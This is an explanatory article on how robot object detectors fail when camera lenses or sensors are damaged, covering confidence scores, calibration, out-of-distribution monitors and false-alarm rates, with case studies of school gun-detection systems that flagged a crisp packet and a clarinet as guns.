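# Out-of-distribution detection and robustness of robot perception under sensor damage

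## How a robot recognises objects and how errors are counted

Robot perception is how a robot turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings, such as a person two metres ahead or a phone in somebody's hand. In many robots, the central part is a detector, a learned program that marks and names objects in the sensor data. The detector is trained on labelled images, usually from cameras in good condition. In use, lenses get dirty or scratched and electronics fail, so the detector receives images that differ from those it was trained on. It may then miss objects, report objects that are not there or mistake a harmless object for a dangerous one, sometimes with high confidence.

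Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input differs from the detector's training data. Robustness is how much of its accuracy a detector keeps when its input gets worse. Some of the evidence on both comes from real damage, but much of it comes from damage simulated in software or from undamaged cameras, and results from one setting may not hold in another.

### From light to image

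*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) describes a vehicle camera as five parts: the lens, the camera body, a colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor. Light passes through the lens and the filter to the sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of tiny light receivers. Each receiver measures only how much light hits it, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters (the Bayer filter), in which every block of four has two green, one red and one blue. Each pixel therefore records only one of the three colours. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished image are estimates.

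Demosaicing is one of several jobs of the image signal processor (ISP). *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. The ISP first subtracts the sensor's constant bias and replaces dead or noisy pixels with values from their neighbours. It then demosaics the image, removes noise, adjusts the white balance and corrects colour. Finally, it reduces the brightness range to suit a display, sharpens edges and compresses the file. If the repair step misses a dead pixel, demosaicing will use its wrong value to estimate the colours around it. Sharpening strengthens all fine detail, so it may increase the contrast of a crack's visible edge as well as that of a phone's edge.

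None of these steps checks whether the lens is intact. Ceccarelli and Secci note that a camera with a broken lens still delivers images as usual, but with an extra line or a more complicated pattern on them. Most of the failures they list alter the images without stopping them, so the robot's software may get no error message.

### From image to action

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces what happens next inside two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. A first network turns the pixels into visual features. The detector then considers many candidate boxes, 1,000 for Faster R-CNN and 163,206 for RetinaNet on an image of 640 by 480 pixels. One component adjusts the edges of each box. Another, the classifier, gives the box a score for every class on a fixed list and one for "background", meaning everything not on the list. The detector discards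 boxes that score too low for every listed class. Where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score. Each remaining detection consists of a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The detector passes little information to the rest of the robot. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of robot software, the standard message for a detection is *Detection2D*, which holds a box, a list of possible classes and an optional identity number. Each possible class has a score, which by the convention in ROS's *ObjectHypothesis* lies between 0 and 1. The message does not include the image, so a program that receives it has to fetch the image separately. A program that doesn't will treat a "phone" detection with a score of 0.8 the same way whether the lens was clean or cracked.

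The detector reports only objects that score above a set threshold. If one frame yields "phone" at 0.62 and "bottle" at 0.41, the detector reports only the phone at a threshold of 0.5 but both objects at 0.3. Whoever configures the robot chooses the threshold. DelibFlow's *Object Detection with YOLO*, a manual for running a detector on the head camera of the service robot TiAGo, gives 0.5 as the default. Miller and colleagues used 0.3, and NVIDIA's *isaac_ros_rtdetr*, a detector package for ROS, also has an adjustable minimum score.

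The tracker then links detections from successive frames into one continuing object. The baseline tracker in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) predicts where each known object should appear, matches new detections to the predictions, and starts a new track only from an unmatched detection with a high score. A new track stays provisional until it has lasted a minimum number of frames. The tracker for night-time roads in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires at least half a second and five matches before it passes an object on, and it drops a provisional object after 0.2 seconds without a match. Such rules remove errors that appear only briefly. A crack stays in the same place in the image, however, so a false detection that it causes could recur in frame after frame and satisfy the rules. *ByteTraX* (2026) points out that score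 thresholds in trackers also keep correct detections with low scores out of the tracking process.

The last stage chooses how the robot responds to a tracked object. On TiAGo, a behaviour tree, which is a branching set of rules, selects the next action. One rule might stop the robot for any person within two metres, and another might call a guard for a weapon with a score of at least 0.9. This action threshold can be higher or lower than the reporting threshold, depending on how serious a wrong action would be.

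Robots also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses; radar, which uses radio waves; and depth cameras, which record a distance for each pixel. Detectors for three-dimensional data produce much the same output. In ROS, a *vision_msgs/Detection3D.msg* message has a three-dimensional box instead of a flat one and can include the measured points.

### Counting errors

To count errors, a tester needs images in which people have marked every object. A detection is correct if it names the right class and its box overlaps the marked box well enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In most tests, the IoU must be at least 0.5. A detection that matches no marked object is a false detection, or false positive. A marked object without a matching detection is a missed object, or false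 negative. If a detector's classes include both phones and guns and it labels a phone as a gun, the mistake counts twice, as a false detection of a gun and as a missed phone.

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

precision = correct reports / (correct reports + false detections)

recall = correct reports / (correct reports + missed objects)

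The counts below are invented, for a test set that contains 100 phones.

| Score threshold | Correct reports | False detections | Missed phones | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 57 | 3 | 43 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 57 false detections but also 33 correct detections of phones. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. NVIDIA's *RT DETR*, for example, evaluates a detector for people, forklifts, pallets and robots by AP at an IoU of 0.5.

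AP is useful for comparisons. *FreqAdapt* (2026) uses it to measure how much individual ISP functions contribute to detection in dark photographs. With every function active, mAP was 27.2 out of 100. It fell by 2.0 points without gamma correction, which adjusts brightness and contrast, by 1.1 without noise reduction, and by only 0.2 without white balance. These figures are evidence that detectors depend on image processing, but they don't show how much a broken processor would reduce detection accuracy, because the test used a learned ISP and undamaged cameras. AP also combines results from all thresholds, but a robot runs at only one, so someone who approves a robot needs precision and recall at that threshold.

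Detectors often miss objects even when the camera is undamaged. In tests by Miller and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. On images that the humanoid robot iCub recorded while a person turned objects in front of it, the rates rose to 37.5% and 48.5%. On images from one team's robot fleet in an underground competition, they were 17.2% and 16.5%, but for that test both detectors were trained on about 28,000 of the team's own images. The misses on the iCub images came mostly from the classifier confusing one listed class with another, while 83% to 95% of the misses underground were objects it mistook for background. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will fail on a particular robot.

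A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors outside their training conditions, states that calibration often fails in those conditions, so wrong detections may get high scores and correct ones may get low scores.

The common way to measure calibration is to group reports by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its reports that match a real object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) applies this method to detectors. The detection expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose that 100 reports have an average score of 0.9 and 70 of them are correct, while 300 reports have an average score of 0.2 and 60 are correct.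 The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 0.05. The error is small even though the detector is badly overconfident in the high-score range, where the robot acts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the large number of low-score reports as a drawback of the measure, and adds that missed objects have no score and so need separate treatment. When a lens is damaged, it is worth checking the high-score group separately.

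### Familiar objects in bad images, and unfamiliar objects

A cracked lens changes how a phone looks in an image, but the correct label is still "phone". This is an example of covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change between training and use in P(X), the distribution of images X, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the image, stays the same. The detector still has a correct label available because "phone" is on its list. The definition fits a light crack better than a heavy one, because if the crack hides the phone completely, no detector could identify it from that image alone.

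Semantic shift occurs when a detector is shown a kind of object it was not trained to recognise, such as a clarinet, and it can occur even when the lens is clean. The detector should report nothing, but its classifier can only score the box for background and the classes on its list, and a long dark tube may score well as a gun. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that a security-camera system made this mistake. The list of classes can also be short, and the NVIDIA detector for people and forklifts has only seven.

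*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift (an object of a new class) and covariate shift (a change in how the image looks) as separate axes. A clarinet seen through a cracked lens differs greatly from the training data on both axes if the detector was trained only on clear images of other objects. The two shifts need different remedies, because training on images with cracks may help the detector recognise phones through a crack but will not add clarinets to the classes it can recognise.

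### Robustness and monitoring

A builder can make the detector more robust, so that it still finds the phone through the crack. The builder can also add a monitor, a separate check that estimates, while the robot works, whether the detector can be trusted at that moment. If not, the monitor raises an alarm without correcting the detector's answer, and the robot can switch to a fallback, a safer behaviour such as driving slowly. For missed objects, Miller and colleagues likewise distinguish extra systems, which can warn of a likely miss, from retraining on the viewpoints that caused confusion, which can make misses rarer.

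A robust detector and a monitor cannot replace each other. Even a robust detector is sometimes wrong, and without a monitor nobody finds out in time. A monitor that responds to unfamiliar images may raise alarms all day over a dirty lens even when the detector still works well, because an unfamiliar image does not always cause a wrong answer.

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical monitor, built for an office robot. It forecasts the robot's movement, computes an error score for each forecast and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the average on normal data by a set number of standard deviations, for instance three. It reached an AUROC of 96% when noise was added to the robot's position readings. However, the monitor uses motion data rather than camera images, and the fault was artificial.

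The most common figure for monitors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases that a monitor catches against the share of good cases that it flags by mistake, over all thresholds. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the area is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

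For example, the monitor might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two images taken through a cracked lens, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three taken through a clean lens. There are six ways to pair a cracked-lens image with a clean-lens one. The 0.9 is higher than all three clean-lens scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The cracked-lens image therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

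The AUROC does not give the number of alarms per day, because it depends on neither the threshold nor the number of images. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two cracked-lens images and flags no clean ones, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both and flags one clean image in three, but the AUROC is 0.83 in both cases. The number of false alarms per day is the number of clean images per day multiplied by the share of them that the chosen threshold flags. A robot that checks ten images a second for eight hours checks 288,000 images. If all of them are clean, a threshold that flags 1% of them gives 2,880 false alarms, and one that flags 0.01% gives about 29.

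*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of monitors for learned control programs, reports both AUROC and the share of good cases flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the bad ones. For one of its nine kinds of anomaly, the two figures favoured different monitors. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) shows how much a system's ranking performance, which AUROC measures, can differ from its performance in use. It tested systems that look for abnormal events in surveillance video at ten frames a second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal frames. Even on the video collection for which each system had been set up, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. The paper associates false-alarm counts of this size with AUROC values between 0.7 and 0.9.

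## Why a damaged image can produce a confident wrong answer

A detector can assign an object to the wrong class with a high score because the score compares the classes on its list with one another. It does not measure how closely the image resembles the training images. If damage weakens the evidence for the right class, another class can score much higher than the rest, even when the image fits none of the classes well.

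### From lost detail to a wrong class

Dirt, blur and dead pixels remove details from an image, such as the screen and rounded corners of a phone. Cracks, scratches and electronic noise add details that are not part of the scene. Some faults do both. For example, a crack in the lens can hide part of the phone's outline and put a long thin edge beside it.

The change then spreads through the network, which computes visual features in layers. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared features from clean photographs with features from artificially degraded copies in open-vocabulary detectors, which take their list of classes as text. Under heavy pixelation, features in the earlier layers examined moved clearly away from their clean values, while those in the deeper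 layers overlapped more with the clean ones.

Some of the disturbance therefore fades as it passes through the network, but the rest still reduces accuracy. Pixelation cut mAP from 46.6 to 26.2 for one version of the detector GLIP, and from 45.4 to 10.1 for one version of YOLO-World. Accuracy fell more for objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels than for large ones, which matters when a robot has to detect a phone in somebody's hand across a room. Motion blur, unlike simulated air turbulence, caused little visible separation between clean and degraded features, so a fault can lower accuracy without shifting the features much.

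The classifier has to score the altered features against the same classes it uses for clear images, and none of those classes means "image too damaged to judge". The closest is "background", but the detector learned that class from clear images of walls, trees and other things outside its other classes.

The classifier first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number. Many detectors then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

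share of class k = exp(raw score of k) / sum of exp(raw score) over all classes

The raw scores below are invented, for a classifier with only three classes and no background.

| Class | Raw score, clean image | Share | Raw score, damaged image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4.0 | 84% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Tool | 2.0 | 11% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Gun | 1.0 | 4% | 3.5 | 92% |

For the clean image, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the largest is 84% of their sum. For the damaged image, they are 1.6, 1.2 and 33.1, and the largest is 92% of their sum. The confidence score rose from 84% to 92% even though the best raw score fell from 4.0 to 3.5, because softmax depends only on the gaps between raw scores. The gap between first and second place grew from 2.0 to 3.0.

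Subtracting 10 from all three scores from the damaged image would still give "gun" 92%, because softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores. That level might have shown that no class fitted well, so some monitors, such as those based on energy scores, use the raw scores instead. The example shows only that softmax does not correct for a crack that raises the raw score for "gun", not how often cracks do so.

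### Detectors that score each class separately

Other detectors convert each raw score separately, usually with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−raw score)). For example, the YOLOv8x detector in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) produces 80 class probabilities for each box, and they need not add up to 1. With the raw scores from the table, the sigmoid gives 98% for phone, 88% for tool and 73% for gun on the clean image. On the damaged image it gives 62%, 55% and 97%, so the wrong class, gun, still gets the highest score, and that score is very high.

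Separate scoring helps when damage weakens the evidence for every class, so that all the raw scores are low. Suppose the damaged image produced −3.0 for phone, −3.2 for tool and −2.0 for gun. Softmax without a background class would give gun 60%, because gun still has the highest score. The sigmoid would give it 12%, and at the usual thresholds the detector would report nothing. Separate scoring does not help if damage strengthens the evidence for one of the classes.

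Miller and colleagues describe another safeguard in some earlier YOLO detectors. These detectors multiply each class score by an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. An objectness of 0.3 would reduce a gun score of 0.97 to 0.29. But when the camera views a real phone through a cracked lens, the box does contain an object, so its objectness may stay high even though its class is wrong.

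### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the design of a large family of networks leads to high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or a close variant of it.

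Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, the raw scores are f(x) = Vx + a, where x is the list of pixel values, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. The proof multiplies the input by a growing number α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex (a straight line can't leave one and come back), αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each raw score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the class with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so softmax gives that class a share that approaches 100%.

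Suppose that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is an α > 0 and a class k such that the softmax share of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. For example, if two classes have raw scores of 2α and α, the leading class has a share of 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5.

The theorem concerns networks that use softmax. If a network instead scores each class separately, a class score approaches 100% along such a path only if its raw score keeps rising. If all the raw scores keep falling, all the class scores approach zero.

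A camera cannot produce an image arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and even a pixel stuck at full brightness only reaches the maximum. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, so they tested images within these limits. They scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until a network gave 99.9% confidence, then moved the values back into the valid range. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

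That test searched for inputs that produce high confidence, whereas the effects of a crack are not selected for this. Confidence was lower on ordinary noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 82.5% confidence on noise, against 94.9% on normal test photographs. Extra training on noise lowered its average confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. On photographs from the related collection CIFAR-100, however, average confidence was 76.4% both with and without the strongest form of this training. A picture taken through a cracked lens resembles an ordinary photograph much more than it resembles noise. The theorem rules out a general assumption that unfamiliar images get low scores, but it does not predict the score of a particular damaged image.

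### Calibration when images change

High scores would do less harm if they stayed calibrated on damaged images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large test of whether they do. It tested classifiers, which name a whole image without drawing boxes, on images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption got stronger. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the median calibration error over the corruptions was 0.127, and for the worst quarter it was at least 0.288.

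The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by one number chosen on undamaged images. It lowered the median error to 0.049, but the error for the worst quarter was still at least 0.180. The earlier invented example suggests why. Dividing its raw scores by 2 lowers the confidence in "gun" for the damaged image from 92% to 71%, but it also lowers the confidence in "phone" for the clean image from 84% to 63%, so the wrong answer still has the higher confidence. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked better, with a median error of 0.037 and an error of at least 0.110 for the worst quarter.

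Recent measurements on detectors are less uniform. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night. The cameras were undamaged. Calibration errors were as follows:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
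| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The other two YOLO detectors also had errors below 0.03 in every condition. Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based detector DETR started with large errors that grew in bad weather. DETR's mAP was only 0.28 in clear weather, so its results may not represent a well-trained version. The low YOLO errors should also be read with caution, because low-score detections can dominate this measure. The measure also doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low.

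In *Ev-YOLO* (2026), a standard YOLO detector trained on the driving collection KITTI became substantially overconfident on two other driving collections, MUSES and nuScenes. Nobody had recalibrated this detector, but according to the paper, recalibration on familiar data transfers poorly. Mahin and colleagues got different results with YOLO detectors, so a buyer can't infer calibration from a detector's name. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* reports that calibration errors under such shifts can also vary by class, object size and region. A crack covers only part of the image, so an acceptable average could hide poor calibration in that part.

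Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, have a similar problem. The 2026 paper *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* computes confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer. In its tests on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was nearly constant at about 0.999. A score that barely changes cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the camera is damaged.

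### Context and texture

The features for a box also depend on what surrounds the object, because the network combines information from a wide area of the image. If many training pictures of guns show fingers closed around a grip, that hand pose becomes evidence for "gun". In a clear picture of someone holding a phone, the phone's screen and corners can outweigh that evidence. If dirt hides them, the hand pose and the typical scene make up more of the remaining evidence. In 2025, a security system at Kenwood High School in Maryland mistook a crisp packet in a student's hands for a gun, but we can't tell from one incident how much the hands contributed and how much the packet did.

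A proper test of this explanation would keep the damage constant and change only the hand or the scene. The closest experiment on a robot is the iCub test by Miller and colleagues, which used unusual views of books, bottles and cups. Confusion with another listed class accounted for about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's, compared with 12% and 10% on COCO. Miller and colleagues attribute this to viewpoints that were rare in the training images. The result supports the part of the explanation that says a detector often outputs another known class when the usual distinguishing view is missing, but it doesn't show that the hand influenced which class was output.

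Poor visual detail can cause vision-language models to misjudge which objects are present. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) tested this by adding noise to images, shrinking them to 112 by 112 pixels, and using a weaker image encoder, the part that turns pixels into features. Each change made the model less accurate at judging whether a named object was present, and a stronger encoder made it more accurate.

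*NoLan* (2026) found a different cause. It tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder by itself on cases where the model had answered wrongly about whether an object was present, and the encoder's features usually contained the right answer. The paper attributes the errors to language priors, which are expectations the model learned from text about which things occur together. *Watch Closely* (2025) describes how the two causes can combine. The encoder may misread a small object, and the language part may then add other objects that aren't in the image because of that mistake.

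These results make it plausible that context influences the answer, but none of the experiments varied hand pose or scene on a damaged camera. The results also do not carry over directly to ordinary detectors, which have no language component. Pathak and colleagues found that in open-vocabulary detectors, which do process text, language did little to restore accuracy once the visual features had degraded.

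Reliance on texture, the fine surface pattern of an object, may also contribute to these errors. Mahin and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that relying on texture makes networks less robust and that training them to use shape helps. Blur removes fine texture before it removes a large outline, so a detector that relies on texture would lose the information it uses while the object's outline was still visible. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, but this was a deliberate attack in which they computed the surface pattern to cause the error.

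### When damage causes misses instead

Damage lowers confidence when it weakens the evidence for every listed class and leaves "background" as the best match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector gives a blurred phone raw scores of 1.0 for phone, 0.5 for tool, 0.4 for gun and 3.0 for background. Softmax turns these into 77% for background and 10% for phone. Phone falls below a 50% threshold, so the detector reports nothing. Taylor and colleagues note that a miss like this leaves no trace while the robot is running, whereas a false detection produces a report that somebody can check.

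Most of the evidence from difficult images suggests that detectors miss objects more often than they make false detections. In a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues, cited by Taylor and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN detector trained on one driving dataset missed 58.1% of the objects in another, and 13.2% of its detections were wrong. That is about 58 misses and 6 false detections for every 100 objects.

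Miller and colleagues also tested detectors on photographs taken in poor light. Faster R-CNN mistook 54% of the objects it missed for background and 23% for another listed class, the kind of error in which a detector labels a phone as a gun. For RetinaNet, the figures were 67% and 20%.

The measurements by Mahin and colleagues do not fit this explanation neatly. The table below shows errors per 100 real objects on clear days and at night, calculated from their precision and recall figures. It leaves out buses and trucks because the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people.

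| Detector and class | Missed, clear | Missed, night | False detections, clear | False detections, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 19 | 32 | 86 | 311 |
| Faster R-CNN, people | 41 | 61 | 111 | 85 |
| DETR, cars | 24 | 39 | 112 | 276 |
| DETR, people | 45 | 69 | 108 | 59 |

At night, both detectors missed more cars and more people. False detections of cars roughly tripled for Faster R-CNN and more than doubled for DETR, while false detections of people fell. The clear and night images come from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole change. Still, the same detector produced more false detections of cars and fewer of people on the same images, so a test on people alone would not have revealed the problem with cars.

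Vision-language models also differ in their errors. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) found that CLIP named non-existent objects more often under low light and motion blur, and that it omitted many safety-critical objects in all conditions. SigLIP, a similar model, named fewer non-existent objects but still omitted many real ones.

On this evidence, damage is likely to cause more misses than false detections in most cases, though some classes and detectors are exceptions. The evidence comes mainly from tests of undamaged cameras in darkness, bad weather and new locations. Darkness mostly removes detail, whereas a crack also adds it, so a cracked lens could produce a larger share of false detections than appeared in these tests.

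The threshold also affects whether missed objects or false detections are more common. Taylor and colleagues used clear-day data to set a threshold for YOLOv8x so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. Lower thresholds brought the night miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

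## Harmless objects reported as weapons

A false detection does harm when a person, or the robot itself, acts on it. Some well-documented examples come from American schools that use software to search camera images for guns. The cameras in the three cases below were fixed to buildings, and the published accounts mention no dirt, cracks or electronic faults. The cases are therefore examples of what can follow a false detection, not evidence of how often sensor damage causes one.

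### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. One of them, a 16-year-old, had a packet of crisps. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, a program from a Virginia company of the same name, which searches video for visible guns and sends an alert when it finds a likely one. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

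| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

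At least six police cars came, according to the students' legal complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

Two groups of people had already checked the alert before the principal reported it. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the image closely resembled a gun in somebody's hand, so the team verified it and forwarded it to the district with a short video and the camera's location. The district's reviewers, according to the complaint, then recognised a packet of crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the police still came.

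Under the district's procedure, the central safety office decides whether to cancel an alert or validate it and call the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts only for information. The state's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the text message that cancels the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

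The warning also reached the officers without the principal's uncertainty. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, the principal had written that the object "might not" be a weapon. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. The picture could have corrected that expectation, but the students allege that the officers had it and did not look at it before drawing their guns.

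The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector also found that the district loses control of alerts once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It had told investigators that principals were trained before Omnilert went live, but it supplied no attendance records, so the inspector could not confirm this. UA.News reports that the Kenwood principal had received no training on Omnilert.

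### What set off the alert

The inspector's report attributes the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, and states that Omnilert did not detect the crisp packet by itself as a threat. The investigators described an unidentified item near the hip or pocket that extended slightly beyond the fingers at a slight angle. Omnilert's spokesman cited the lighting and the packet's colouring as well as the way the student held it. In a television interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*, the student recalled holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out".

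All three accounts mention the hand, but it is unclear from them how much it contributed to the false detection. The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector's report mentions no test of the same pose with an empty hand or of the same packet held differently. The item extending beyond the fingers may also have contributed, since a gun barrel does the same.

Omnilert has advertised that its software tells guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, as The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes. The same article reports that, according to the inspector, 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, and UA.News gives the figure as more than 99%. The Baltimore Banner reports only that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. An alert about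 a toy gun, or about the pistol on a school police officer's belt, might need no police response even though the detector had found something gun-shaped or a real gun, so the share of false alerts could be lower than 99%, though it is probably still very high.

According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If the ratings were calibrated, nine out of ten alerts with that rating would show real guns. If fewer than 1% of all alerts showed real guns, then alerts rated at 90% could make up at most 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%, of the total. So either alerts with that rating were very rare, or the rating greatly overstated the chance of a gun. We can't tell which, because the accounts of the case don't include the ratings of the other alerts.

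### The lawsuit and the replies

On 17 November 2026, the four students, three of them by then at college, filed a lawsuit in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County, according to EssentiallySports' *Fact Check* (2026). Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* reports that the defendants include Omnilert, the county, its police department and the school system. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

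In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation of the alert, whereas school officials said in 2025 that the principal did not know about the cancellation. If the principal knowingly overrode it, the school needs a clearer rule about who may call the police. If the principal never saw it, the alert should change on screen when somebody cancels it, so that nobody can open or forward it without seeing that it was canceled.

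The inspector found no evidence of racial bias in the software. The student's grandfather rejects that finding and doubts that the principal would have reported the alert if the students, who are Black, had been white. The inspector's finding covers only the software, so it does not settle whether race affected the principal's decision.

Tangermann's *An AI Mistook a Doritos Bag for a Gun* reports that shortly after the incident, Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had "functioned as intended". The superintendent of schools at the time also said the program had done its job, because it had raised an alert for people to check. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised, told WMAR-2 News that what happened to the students "should not have happened", and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The school system declined to comment on the lawsuit but defended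 the software in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) as one layer of its approach to school safety.

The claim that the system worked as intended is hard to test because it includes no numerical standard. If the system is meant to alert people to anything that might be a gun, almost any false alert is consistent with the claim. To hold a supplier to it, a buyer needs a stated limit on false alerts per day and on missed guns.

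### Florida and Nashville

In December 2025, a detector flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school uses ZeroEyes, a system from a Pennsylvania company that trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. When the software finds a possible gun, analysts at the company's monitoring centre are supposed to confirm it before anyone notifies the school or the police. This human check "apparently failed", according to Jacobs, and the school went into full lockdown. At Kenwood, a second group of reviewers had caught the company's mistake, but Jacobs describes no second check in Florida.

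The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests that the student may have held the clarinet like a gun. If so, the hand pose could again have contributed. A reviewer who sees someone holding a long dark tube in a shooting pose has some reason to raise the alarm.

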